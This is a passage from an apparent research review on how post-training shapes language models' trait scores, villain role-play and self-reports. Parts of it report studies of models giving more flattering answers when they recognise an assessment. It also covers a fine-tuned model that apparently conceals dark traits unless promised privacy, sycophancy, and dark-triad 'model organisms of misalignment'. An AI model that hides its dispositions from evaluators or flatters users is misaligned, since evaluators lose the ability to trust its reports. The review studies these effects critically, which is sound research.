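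They also compared versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from successive stages of post-training. The table shows character fidelity, then the gap averaged over fidelity, human-likeness and storyline quality.

| Stage | Moral | Immoral | Fidelity gap | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.88 | 13.44 | 2.44 | 4.53 |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 16.67 | 7.01 | 9.66 | 7.63 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 15.24 | 7.58 | 7.66 | 6.53 |

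Preference tuning nearly halved the model's fidelity to immoral characters and left its fidelity to moral ones about the same. This is the best evidence so far that post-training makes models worse at playing villains. General weakness at writing would not explain the drop, because storyline quality in the immoral scenes rose from 26.7 to 40.0 at the same stage.

It is less clear whether the cause should be called safety training. If the 3.1 version used preference pairs like those of Olmo 3, many of which favor a big model's answer over a small model's, the loss may be a by-product of learning to write like the big model. The evidence also comes from one model family, and the comparison starts after supervised fine-tuning, when some of the average gap was already present. Jun and colleagues accept that immoral profiles may be harder to play for reasons unrelated to training, since they contain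 more conflict and manipulation.

### Judges and amplified villains

Human ratings make it less likely that the gap comes only from the judge's preferences. Jun and colleagues asked annotators to rate a sample of the scenes out of 5 and told them not to reward or punish a character's morality. Moral characters still scored higher, with 3.19 to 2.69 for one model and 3.63 to 3.39 for another. The sample was small, and only one person rated each character.

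A decoding experiment bears on both the judge and the nature of the suppression. At every token, the researchers ran the model twice, once with the full profile and once with the immoral parts removed. They then chose the next token using the weights

w ∝ p_full² / p_clean

where p_full and p_clean are the token's probabilities under the two profiles. A word with a probability of 0.02 under the full profile and 0.005 under the cleaned one gets a weight of 0.08. A word at 0.02 under both keeps a weight of 0.02. The method therefore favours whatever the villainous parts of the profile made more likely.

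Amplification raised fidelity to immoral characters from 6.4 to 14.4 in Qwen3-8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 in Mistral-Small, with no retraining. A judge biased against villainy would have lowered these scores. The result also suggests that villainous material was already present in the models' probabilities but had too little influence on what they wrote, which fits a partly expressed trait better than a missing one. However, amplification might only make a villain more blatant, and a judge that checks the dialogue against a profile could reward that. A safety classifier flagged at most 0.7% of the amplified villains' lines as unsafe, though the rate roughly doubled for both models.

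### Toxic personas on a moral questionnaire

Chat models show little reluctance to play a villain when the role only requires answering questions. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B play eight toxic personas, including a vindictive gossip columnist, a ruthless hedge-fund executive and a cult lieutenant. The personas served as a comparison in a study of emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave broadly. In character, the models answered the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has six items each on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, rated from 0 to 5.

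When answering as themselves, these chat models put more weight on care and fairness than on authority and purity. As toxic personas, they scored low on care and fairness, while loyalty, authority or purity sometimes reached the top of the scale. So they didn't just choose the worst-sounding answer to every question. But much of this pattern comes from the prompts. The gang enforcer's description, for instance, says he values loyalty over fairness. The experiment shows that the models will answer as a cruel person and give ratings that roughly match such a person's values. It doesn't test whether they can write convincing dialogue for one, because they only had to answer with a number from 0 to 5.

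### Willing but unconvincing

These results can be consistent with those of Geng and colleagues, who found that naming a character brought out harmful traits that a bare trait instruction often failed to produce. Their threshold was ten strong responses out of 150, whereas Moral RolePlay deducts points for every lapse. Suppose a model stays in character in 90% of its turns, each independent of the others. It would produce about 135 strong responses out of 150, well above the threshold, but its chance of completing a ten-turn scene without a lapse would be only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

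Showing a single trait is also easier than playing a whole character. Claude's Maeve would probably score high on hostility, so the elicited rise for that trait would be large, but the portrayal is still poor. Jun and colleagues found that models take on a villain's personality more easily than a villain's goals and moral principles. As they put more immoral characters into a scene, scores held fairly steady when the immorality in the profiles lay in traits such as low agreeableness, and fell most when it lay in goals and principles.

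The choice of rubric matters for the same reason. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests how well models keep to an assigned role, includes an antagonist who must stay threatening, contemptuous or coldly amused. A model departs from the role if it shows sympathy for the player or becomes a helpful guide. The shouting Maeve did badly on a test of how well a model plays a particular villain, but she might do well on this one because she doesn't become sympathetic or helpful.

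Low fidelity to a character is therefore weak evidence that post-training has removed a trait, or even that the model avoids showing it. Future studies could have human raters score each turn separately for how strongly it expresses the trait and how well it fits the character. A model that avoids the trait would score low on both, while one that expresses it but portrays the character poorly would score low only on fit. Running the same scenes on base models would then show which problem post-training had caused.

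## Are low scores partly self-presentation?

People often make themselves look better than they are on personality questionnaires, especially when the result matters to them. Psychologists call this social desirability bias. If chat models do something similar, a low score for cruelty or vanity may partly reflect which answers are socially desirable. That would favour the third reading of a low score, in which only the self-description has changed.

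A person who fakes a test knows roughly what the honest answers would be, but nobody has shown that a language model has honest answers and withholds them. For a model, "self-presentation" means only that its answers become more flattering when the context suggests an assessment.

### One question or twenty

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, looked for this pattern by changing how many questions a model received at once. They split a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches of one to 20 items and started a new conversation for each batch. Twenty items are easier to identify as a personality test than a single statement about worrying. The table shows GPT-4's average scores on the five-point scale.

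| Trait | One item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

Every score moved in the flattering direction, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. A shift that large would move an average person above about 88% of people. Going from one item to ten moved Llama 3 by 0.98 standard deviations and Claude 3 Opus by 0.62, but Llama 2 by only 0.18. All eight models shifted, and newer and bigger ones generally shifted more.

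The researchers also showed the models five randomly chosen items and asked where the items came from. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. Models that recognised the survey more often tended to show more bias.

GPT-4's answers to single items became more flattering when the prompt stated that the question came from a Big Five survey, by about as much as when it saw five items together. The label alone had this effect, since there were no other answers to be consistent with. This counts against a more mundane explanation, that a model gives a cautious middling answer to one item but settles into a consistent character when it answers many at once. GPT-4's single-item scores do lie fairly close to the midpoint of 3, which fits that explanation.

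A habit of agreeing with statements explains some of the shift. When Salecha and colleagues worded every item positively, the average change was 0.76 points, and when they reversed every item by adding negations, it was 0.37. If agreement raises the first figure as much as it lowers the second, the shift without it is their average, about 0.57 points. This estimate assumes the models interpreted the negations correctly, which is uncertain.

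The number of questions in a prompt can change how much suppression a study finds, and the study may not report that number. In tests by Salecha and colleagues, GPT-4's neuroticism score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.47 to about 0.26 as the number of questions grew. If a base model scored 0.47 regardless of the number, a researcher comparing it with GPT-4 would find no suppression with small batches of questions and a drop of about 0.21 with large ones. Salecha and colleagues did not test base models, however, so their results don't show that post-training causes the bias toward desirable answers.

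### Does post-training add to the bias?

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, did compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They first checked how easily models can tell what a questionnaire item measures. Seven chat models saw an item and the definition of a trait or value, and had to say whether the one measured the other. Their average F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.69 to 0.83 across four human questionnaires. For replies to everyday requests, which people's ratings had linked to the same traits and values, it was 0.09. (A link that rests on correlations between people's ratings may be hard for anyone to guess from the words.)

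The researchers then rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. On a questionnaire about human values, they measured the share of variation in a model's answers that depended on which value an item was about. With the original wording, this share rose from 0.417 in the base models to 0.613 in the instruction-tuned ones. With the rewritten items, it barely changed, from 0.453 to 0.447. So instruction tuning seems to have strengthened the models' responses to recognisable items in particular. But the comparison included only four pairs of models, and the personality questionnaire showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

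Their comparison of questionnaires with everyday replies bears more directly on self-presentation. Tuning raised the questionnaire scores for prosocial values in 11 of 12 comparisons. When the researchers measured the probability that each model gave to prewritten replies expressing the same values, the scores rose in seven comparisons and fell in five. Tuning shifted the models' preferences among replies in much the same way in each pair, but those shifts didn't resemble the changes on the questionnaire. The comparison didn't cover dark traits, but it is good evidence that a questionnaire can show a general improvement in character that doesn't appear in ordinary replies.

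### Asking indirectly

Survey researchers reduce self-presentation bias by asking indirectly. To measure attitudes to foreigners, for instance, they describe a worker whose age, experience, pay and nationality vary at random, and ask whether the pay is fair. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave four sets of such descriptions to eleven base and instruction-tuned models and to about 500 people per set. In one set, people felt more distant from Muslims and from people born in mainly Muslim countries. Some of the models showed the opposite pattern and rated Syrians as closer than Poles.

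Weeber and colleagues conclude that indirect questions, which reduce socially desirable answers in people, don't do so in models. This was most pronounced in instruction-tuned models, even though other tests found ordinary prejudices in them. The researchers suspect that naming a disadvantaged group is enough to bring out the answers learned in post-training.

They study prejudice, but the result casts doubt on TRAIT, which also asks indirectly, through scenarios. A callous option in a TRAIT scenario is usually as easy to spot as the word "Syrian" in a description of a worker.

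### Choosing between equally flattering statements

Another remedy from human testing makes the respondent choose between two statements that sound equally good. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built a Big Five test of this kind. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate, from 1 to 9, how desirable each candidate statement would be in an adult, and averaged 30 ratings from each model. As a check, they had the same models rate 100 adjectives that people had already rated, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.95.

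An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs of statements. The two statements in a pair had to concern different traits and be as close as possible in desirability. In the final test, paired statements differed in desirability by 0.03 points on average and 0.18 at most. Three of the pairs illustrate this matching.

| Left statement | Rating | Right statement | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect others (agreeableness) | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure (low neuroticism) | 9.00 |
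| Make plans and stick to them (conscientiousness) | 8.75 | Cheer people up (extraversion) | 8.68 |
| Cut others to pieces (low agreeableness) | 1.00 | Dislike myself (neuroticism) | 1.02 |

The respondent says which statement fits better, and by how much, on a seven-point scale. In the scoring model, each statement has a utility u, which depends on the respondent's traits, and the answer depends on the difference

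η = (u_right − u_left) / √2

Suppose that pressure to look good adds λs to a statement's utility, where s is the statement's desirability and λ is the strength of the pressure. On an ordinary rating scale, all of λs affects the answer, but when two statements are compared as a pair, only the difference λ(s_right − s_left) does. With λ = 0.5, a statement with a desirability of 9 gains 4.5 on a rating scale, while the pair with the largest gap in desirability gains only 0.09 before the division by √2.

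Okada and colleagues tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model answered as 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to make a really good impression. For each trait, the researchers divided the average change between the two instructions by the standard deviation of the changes. All 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly in the flattering direction with ordinary ratings, but only four did with paired statements.

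The figure of four out of 45 slightly overstates how complete the remedy is. With 50 profiles and the paper's strict correction for multiple tests, a shift smaller than about half a standard deviation wouldn't count as significant, and the researchers acknowledge that some models still shifted noticeably. The paired test also recovered the assigned profiles less accurately, though most correlations stayed at 0.50 or above. Some of the lost accuracy may come from having 30 answers per profile instead of 60.

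A more serious problem for studying suppression is that the test can remove real improvements along with faked ones, because each pair contains either two good statements or two bad ones. If post-training really made a model kinder, calmer and more diligent by the same amount, the utilities of both statements in a pair would move together and the difference between them would hardly change. This matters more for models than for people, because Zierahn and colleagues found that four of the five traits nearly merge into one in models.

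This study has no comparable test for the Dark Triad, but the third pair in the table suggests how such a test could work. A model that has to choose between vindictiveness and self-loathing can't reject both. Its answers would show which faults it is more likely to report, but not whether it has many or few.

### Job interviews and court reports

The next experiment measures dark traits and leaves the pressure to look good or bad mostly unstated. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the Dark Triad part of TRAIT, which has about 1,000 multiple-choice scenarios per trait. The models were DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Grok 4.3, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen 2.5. Only the text before the scenarios varied.

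The baseline text told the models that their answers were private, that nobody would judge, score or share them, and that there were no right or wrong answers. With this text, the models' median score was highest on Machiavellianism and lower on narcissism. Most models scored close to zero on psychopathy, but a few, including Mistral Large 3, scored high. The other four texts described a reason to look good or bad without telling the models how to answer.

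| Implied pressure | Situation | Machiavellianism and narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look good, job | Selection for a post at a psychological treatment centre | Fell in most models | Fell in all seven |
| Look good, court | Review of readiness for looser custody and release | Fell less, with a few slight rises | Mostly small falls, but rose in DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3 |
| Look bad, job | Selection of a leader who will make decisions that hurt employees | Rose in most models | Mixed |
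| Look bad, court | Assessment that may lead to treatment instead of punishment | Mixed | Mixed |

Implied pressure to look good therefore lowered scores fairly reliably, at least in the job setting. Pressure to look bad was less effective. Popa and colleagues suggest that the incentive to look bad may have been unclear, or that post-training may have discouraged the models from giving antisocial answers.

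To find out, the researchers added explicit instructions. The job version told the model to project "a ruthless strategic profile" and show that it was ready to make decisions that hurt employees. Machiavellianism and narcissism scores then rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models. Psychopathy scores rose less evenly, though still by a lot in several models. The models could therefore produce high scores on a test whose designers had reported trouble eliciting psychopathy by prompting. The court version told the model to fake severe psychological impairment. Scores unsurprisingly rose less, because someone faking impairment has no particular reason to seem vain or scheming.

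The job instruction comes close to naming Machiavellianism, so its effect is more like that of the trait instructions in Lee and colleagues' experiment than that of an incentive alone. The implied versions have the same problem to a lesser degree. Caring advice suits a psychological treatment centre, and hard advice suits a company that is cutting staff. TRAIT asks for advice, so the model may have been adapting its answers to the setting rather than trying to impress an assessor. A control could describe the same jobs but say that the answers would not affect selection. If the scores still moved, the setting would be responsible.

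Popa and colleagues also used only one wording for each situation, reasoning that TRAIT is not very sensitive to paraphrase. But in the original TRAIT results, GPT-4's prompted psychopathy score varied greatly with the template, so a second wording might have given quite different changes.

### Size and consistency of a change

The experiment reports each change in two ways. The first is the plain difference in the trait score. The second asks whether the answers that changed mostly changed in one direction. Let n₀₁ be the number of items that went from a low-trait answer to a high-trait one, and n₁₀ the number that went the other way. The matched odds ratio and the directional index are

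OR = (n₀₁ + 0.5) / (n₁₀ + 0.5)

Q = (OR − 1) / (OR + 1)

Q runs from −1, when nearly all changes are decreases, to 1, when nearly all are increases. The added halves prevent division by zero.

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 items move up and 20 move down. The score rises by (400 − 20)/1,000, or 38 points. The odds ratio is 400.5/20.5 = 19.5, and the index is 18.5/20.5 = 0.90. Now suppose that nine of the 1,000 items move up and none move down. The score rises by a trivial 0.9 points, but the odds ratio is 9.5/0.5 = 19 and the index is again 0.90.

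A significance test doesn't separate the two cases either. Popa and colleagues used McNemar's test, which gives the probability of such a lopsided split if each changed item were equally likely to move either way. For nine increases and no decreases, the two-sided probability is 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.004, before their correction for 84 tests. Readers therefore need the change in points as well as the index, especially for psychopathy. If a model chooses the psychopathic answer on 1% of items under the baseline text, its score can fall by at most one point, however strongly it responds to the pressure to look good.

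The experiment measures the gap between answering in private and answering under assessment. Its baseline, a promise of privacy, isn't p0, the neutral prompt in the formula for default suppression, because an ordinary user makes no such promise. Suppose a model scored 0.15 on Machiavellianism with no introduction, 0.20 with the promise and 0.10 in the job interview. The measured fall would be 0.10, but half of it would come from the promise raising the starting score.

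### When GPT-4.1 doesn't answer

Under the implied pressures, the models typically failed to answer fewer than 2% of items. But when GPT-4.1 was explicitly instructed to look bad, between 37.4% and 61.1% of its responses were missing or filtered, most notably in the court setting. Popa and colleagues think its safety mechanisms were probably responsible. Among the answers that remained, its scores rose about as strongly as any other model's.

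Those rises leave out a large part of the model's behaviour. If 611 of 1,000 answers were missing and 350 of the remaining 389 were high-trait, the score among valid answers would be 350/389 = 0.90. Counting every missing answer as low would give 0.35, and counting every one as high would give 0.96. With a baseline of 0.10, the rise could therefore be anywhere from 25 to 86 points. Even at the lower omission rate of 37.4%, if the score among valid answers were 0.90, the score across all answers could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.94.

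As with refusals on questionnaires, the unanswered items may differ from the answered ones. If the model answers only when the high-trait option is fairly mild, the score overstates its willingness to be callous. Comparing the baseline and new scores on the same answered items would remove one source of error, but it wouldn't show how the model would have answered the others.

GPT-4.1 often refused to play the role, but played it thoroughly when it complied. Grok 4.3 left 7.5% to 20.9% of items unanswered in the explicit court setting, and Qwen 2.5 skipped 12.0% of psychopathy items. A single trait score doesn't show this mixture of resistance and compliance.

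### Public and private answers

A promise of privacy strongly affected a model trained on dark-personality answers. In *ANCHOR*, Song and Qi (2026) trained the model to act as a convincing malicious user in tests of AI agents, then checked the result with the Short Dark Triad questionnaire. They gave the questionnaire in the standard way in the "public" condition, and in the "private" condition they told the model that the evaluation was only for internal use and that it could be as honest as possible.

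The fine-tuned model scored low in public, especially on psychopathy, and high on all three traits in private, with a gap of 1.04 points. The original model, when prompted to play someone with dark traits, scored high in both conditions. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuned model had learned to conceal its traits as a malicious person would.

This is in one respect better evidence of concealment than the other experiments offer, because the researchers know what they trained the model to produce and so have a reason to think the private score is closer to its usual behaviour. But the role-play comparison doesn't test the private wording very well. A prompt that tells a model to show dark traits should produce little concealment, and the role-play scores were already high in public, so they had less room to rise in private.

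The missing comparison is with the original model when it has neither the dark training nor the role. The part of the gap that belongs to the training would be

[T(tuned, private) − T(tuned, public)] − [T(original, private) − T(original, public)]

If the original model's score rose by a hypothetical 0.60 points in private, only 0.44 of the 1.04-point gap would come from the dark-personality training. Some rise is plausible, because most of the seven ordinary chat models that Popa and colleagues tested scored higher when promised privacy than in a job interview.

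Promising a model that its answers are private could raise its scores without revealing traits it had been hiding. In a story, a character who is told that nobody will read his answers is probably about to confess, since the author would otherwise have little reason to mention secrecy. A model trained to continue text could learn that expectation, and asking it to be "as honest as possible" implies even more strongly that there is something to admit. If so, the private wording works like a weak instruction to show the trait.

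Some evidence suggests that asking a model to be honest does not automatically change its answers. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, had three chat models answer American survey questions as people of various backgrounds. An introduction that encouraged sincerity did not systematically make the answers less socially desirable. Asking what "this respondent" would think, instead of addressing the model as the respondent, worked more reliably, at least for Llama-3.1-8B. The questions were about refugees and gun laws, and the models were playing ordinary citizens, so the result may not carry over to a questionnaire about cruelty.

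Training on dark answers also does not always teach a model to hide them. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) reports high scores on the Short Dark Triad for models trained this way. Its composite dark model averaged 3.99 for Machiavellianism, 3.76 for narcissism and 3.57 for psychopathy, while the unmodified models averaged 2.73 over the whole test. Low public scores like those in *ANCHOR* may therefore depend on the training examples or on the model.

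The same study includes "light" models, which were trained on the opposite answers and averaged 1.89. They would make a good test of the private wording. If a promise of secrecy raised their scores as much as the dark models' scores, the wording would be producing higher scores even in models that weren't trained to have dark traits. Concealment would be the better explanation if only the dark models' scores rose.

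## Do trait scores predict what a model does?

If a chat model's questionnaire answers are partly self-presentation, they should predict its behaviour poorly. Han and colleagues tested this on 12 chat models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They adapted tasks that psychologists use to study people and checked whether the models' trait scores predicted the results.

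### Cards, dilemmas and confidence

| Behaviour | Task | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Choose how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad ones lose them | Willingness to take risks |
| Stereotyping | Match names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad" | Strength of the preference for one group |
| Epistemic honesty | Answer factual questions and rate confidence in each answer | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
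| Self-reflective honesty | Review the answers and rate confidence again | Gap between the two ratings |
| Sycophancy | Answer a moral dilemma, then see it again with a user's opposing opinion | Switching to the user's answer |

The expected links between traits and behavior came from research on people. For example, agreeable people tend to conform more, and people with good self-regulation take fewer risks and stereotype less.

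About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. If traits and behaviour were unrelated, only about 5% would have been, so the self-reports probably weren't pure noise. But only 52% of the significant links went in the same direction as in humans, and guessing would give 50%, so a high agreeableness score would not have helped anyone predict whether a model would be more or less sycophantic. The largest models did somewhat better. Across all links, significant or not, 68% matched the human direction for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, though only the Qwen result was clearly better than chance.

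The design made links between trait scores and behavior hard to find, because each model's scores varied only with the system prompt, the temperature and the random seed. If those changes barely affect a model's agreeableness score, the score varies too little to show whether sycophancy changes with it.

To create more variation, Han and colleagues next told the models to be agreeable, using three styles of instruction. They then predicted whether a model had received the instruction, using logistic regression as in their comparison of base and chat models. They report a coefficient of 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy (p = 0.67). The odds that a model had received the instruction were therefore about 52 times higher for each extra standard deviation of self-reported agreeableness, but 3% higher for each extra standard deviation of sycophancy.

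The persona had some effect on behaviour. Across the three styles, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and some of the effects were significant. A coefficient of 0.32 raises the odds by 38%, which is tiny compared with the change in self-reports. A second persona, with good self-regulation, raised self-regulation scores but had no significant effect on risk-taking in any style. Both personas asked for desirable traits, so the experiment doesn't show whether a callous persona would change behaviour.

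### Asking about the act itself

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, several of the same researchers asked whether the problem lay in the questionnaire (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They point out that broad traits predict specific acts weakly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. A generally cautious person may still gamble at cards. The researchers turned to the Theory of Planned Behavior, in which a person's attitude to an act, the expectations of others and a sense of control shape an intention, which leads to the act. In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

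The new questionnaire asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game, rather than whether it was cautious in general. The researchers gave 11 models versions of the four tasks, first in the same conversation as the questionnaire and then in a separate one. Each correlation below is calculated across about 54 runs of the same model, then averaged over the models. The honesty row uses the model's attitude to the behaviour, and the other rows use its intention.

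| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same conversation, the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 on the first three tasks, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for the best Big Five traits. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, which is 16% for the specific questions and less than 0.5% for the Big Five traits.

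But part of that improvement may come from the questions. Kocielnik and colleagues wrote two opposing versions of each questionnaire, such as one about avoiding losses at cards and one about seeking gains. A model that had just evaluated a policy tended to adopt it without being told to. The questionnaire works as a weak instruction, and the model's answers agree with its behaviour because the same text influences both.

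The results for sycophancy fit this explanation. The models' statements about sycophancy were fairly similar whether or not the task followed in the same conversation (a correlation of 0.59), but their sycophantic behaviour in the two settings was unrelated (−0.02). For Qwen 235B, the behaviour almost reversed, with a correlation of −0.96. When the questionnaire and task were in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link overall between trait scores and behaviour. Users rarely give a model a questionnaire before asking it for help, so the right-hand column is the better guide to ordinary use.

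The implicit bias result is the most troubling. A model gave more stereotyped answers in runs where it expressed a stronger intention to sort words without bias. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as agreement with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a prejudice sometimes show the same reversal. Even so, anyone who used the model's stated intention to predict its answers would have been misled.

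Giving the models personas from 30 detailed character descriptions generally made their self-reports more consistent between conversations, but it didn't make them reliable predictors of behavior. The correlation between self-reports and behavior rose only to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell to 0.38 for honesty.

### Larger gaps in some larger models

The problem could also lie in the tasks, since a task that reflects a trait in people may not isolate that trait. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) built 11 short tasks for *ActTraitBench*, each aimed at a single facet, such as trust or anxiety, of a Big Five trait. They kept a task only if people's behaviour in it correlated with their self-reports. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.54 in samples of 47 or 94 people, all answering in Chinese.

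In each task the model gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and then explains its choice in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 scores the response for the trait, and the researchers convert the scores to match the distribution of human ones. The gap between self-report and behaviour is

G = (1/5) Σ (K − D)²

where K is the self-reported score for a trait and D the behavioural one, both from 1 to 5. The sum covers the Big Five, and the researchers average G over three runs. The table shows the result for people and seven of the 14 models, with self-report before behaviour in the middle columns.

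| Respondent | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.59, 3.50 | 2.82, 2.89 | 0.445 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.00, 2.96 | 3.00, 2.49 | 0.189 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.50, 3.95 | 2.67, 2.97 | 0.234 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.33, 3.75 | 2.03, 3.56 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 4.61, 3.28 | 1.44, 3.23 | 1.541 |
| GPT-4o | 3.72, 3.49 | 2.55, 3.33 | 0.283 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.08, 3.79 | 2.22, 2.93 | 0.505 |
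| GLM-5 | 4.89, 3.95 | 1.08, 3.39 | 1.789 |

The gap grows with size among the Qwen3 models. The smallest has a low G only because its answers are all near the midpoint. From the 8-billion-parameter model to the largest, self-reported neuroticism drops by 1.23 points while the behavioural score rises by 0.26. Most of the widening for this trait therefore comes from more favourable self-reports.

More capable models do not always have larger gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is close to the human figure, and the DeepSeek models show no steady trend (0.471 for V3, 0.749 for V3.1 and 0.574 for V4 Pro). Yang and colleagues describe the Qwen3 pattern without claiming a cause, since those models may also differ in training and reasoning.

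The gaps between reported and shown traits are more consistent in direction than in size. All 14 models reported more conscientiousness than they showed, and 13 reported less neuroticism. People's average reported and shown scores differ by at most 0.18 on any trait, so their G of 0.445 must come mainly from individual mismatches that cancel out in the average. The models' mismatches mostly go one way, as social desirability bias would predict. This pattern is some of the best evidence that only the models' self-descriptions have changed. It isn't conclusive, because the judge might rate a chat model's ordinary caution as anxiety, and because Yang and colleagues tested no base models.

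They also assigned the models personas with a target score of 4 or 2 on each trait. The models' self-reports differed from the target by an average of 0.44 points and their behaviour by 0.59, with behaviour further off in 12 of the 14 models. A model whose behaviour did not change with the persona would be off by at least 1.0 on average. For example, if it stayed at 3.4, it would be 0.6 from the high target and 1.4 from the low one. So behaviour in most of these models did respond to the persona, but it matched the target less closely than the questionnaire answers did.

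### When an assigned trait changes the output

Other experiments found large effects on what models write. In *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned three models high or low levels of the six HEXACO traits, which include honesty-humility (sincerity and modesty). Each model then continued 1,199 sentence openings chosen to provoke offensive text. A classifier estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic, and the table gives the averages in percent.

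| Model | No trait assigned | Low agreeableness | High agreeableness | Low honesty-humility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.2 | 33.0 | 6.4 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.2 | 31.8 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.1 | 36.7 | 10.6 | 18.1 |

Low agreeableness made all three models more toxic. Low honesty-humility made them less toxic than they were by default, because they responded with flattery. For example, GPT-4o mini completed a sentence about anyone who criticises the speaker by calling that person an "absolute genius". A toxicity classifier would therefore miss much of what makes a manipulative speaker undesirable, and could even score manipulation as an improvement.

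The researchers also asked questions about two social groups in which the context gave no basis for choosing either, so that the right answer was always "unknown". With accuracy a, n answers that named a group and b of those matching a stereotype, the bias score is

S = (1 − a)(2b/n − 1)

A model that answered correctly 90% of the time and followed the stereotype in three-quarters of its errors would score 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. Low agreeableness had a small but consistent effect, raising the average score from 1.5% to 6.4% in Llama and by about two percentage points in each of the other models.

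In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) used the adjective prompts of Serapio-García and colleagues at full strength, telling models that they were "extremely careless", for example. They report losses of 20 to 40 percentage points on safety tests under low conscientiousness. In a check with varied wordings, they compared high and low conscientiousness directly:

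| Test | High conscientiousness | Low conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.2% | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common false beliefs (TruthfulQA) | 79.9% | 66.5% |
| Everyday moral judgement (ETHICS) | 69.2% | 54.9% |
| Admitting mistakes when challenged | 29.3% | 76.1% |

The last row could reflect more sycophancy or a greater tendency to correct real errors. The drops in the other rows are also ambiguous, since a model playing a careless person might give wrong answers as part of the role.

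A darker persona gives clearer evidence. When GPT-4.1 was given a persona with low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism, its psychopathy score on the Short Dark Triad rose from 1.33 to 4.89 out of 5. Its accuracy on everyday moral judgement fell by 26.4 percentage points, while its accuracy on general knowledge fell by less than three. If the model had been pretending to be incompetent, both would probably have fallen substantially. However, a moral judgement is closer to a questionnaire answer than to an action, so the result shows that the persona changed the model's stated views but doesn't show that the model would treat anyone badly.

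### Why the findings conflict

Some of the conflict disappears when the claim that a model's default trait score predicts its behaviour is separated from the claim that a prompt which changes the score also changes the behaviour. Suppose two chat models rate their own agreeableness at 4.2 and 4.6, and the lower-scoring model writes less toxic text. The default scores would then predict the wrong order, but an instruction to be disagreeable might still make both models more toxic. Both Wang and colleagues and Fitz and colleagues support the second claim but hardly address the first.

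Han and colleagues' persona experiment did test the second claim, but found little evidence for it. This may be partly because they asked for virtues that chat models usually show already, while Fitz and colleagues asked for extreme carelessness. That can't be the full explanation, because high agreeableness cut the average toxicity of Wang and colleagues' three models by more than half, from 20.2 to 8.7.

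The task itself probably matters more. When a prompt describes a disagreeable speaker, the model can complete a sentence in that voice just by sounding disagreeable. In a card game or a moral dilemma, it must first work out what the trait implies, which may be unclear. For example, a kind person has no obvious reason to abandon a moral view because someone else disagrees.

Yang and colleagues' attempt to close the gap supports this. They had models name their own traits, decide which ones the situation involved and plan a consistent response before choosing. This lowered G in 12 of 13 models, by 21% on average. On a subset of seven models, the full procedure reduced G by 0.42 and reminding the model of its persona alone reduced it by 0.33, so the reminder may account for most of the reduction. Giving Han and colleagues' sycophancy task to models with a strongly disagreeable persona would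 help separate the effect of the task from the effect of the request's direction.

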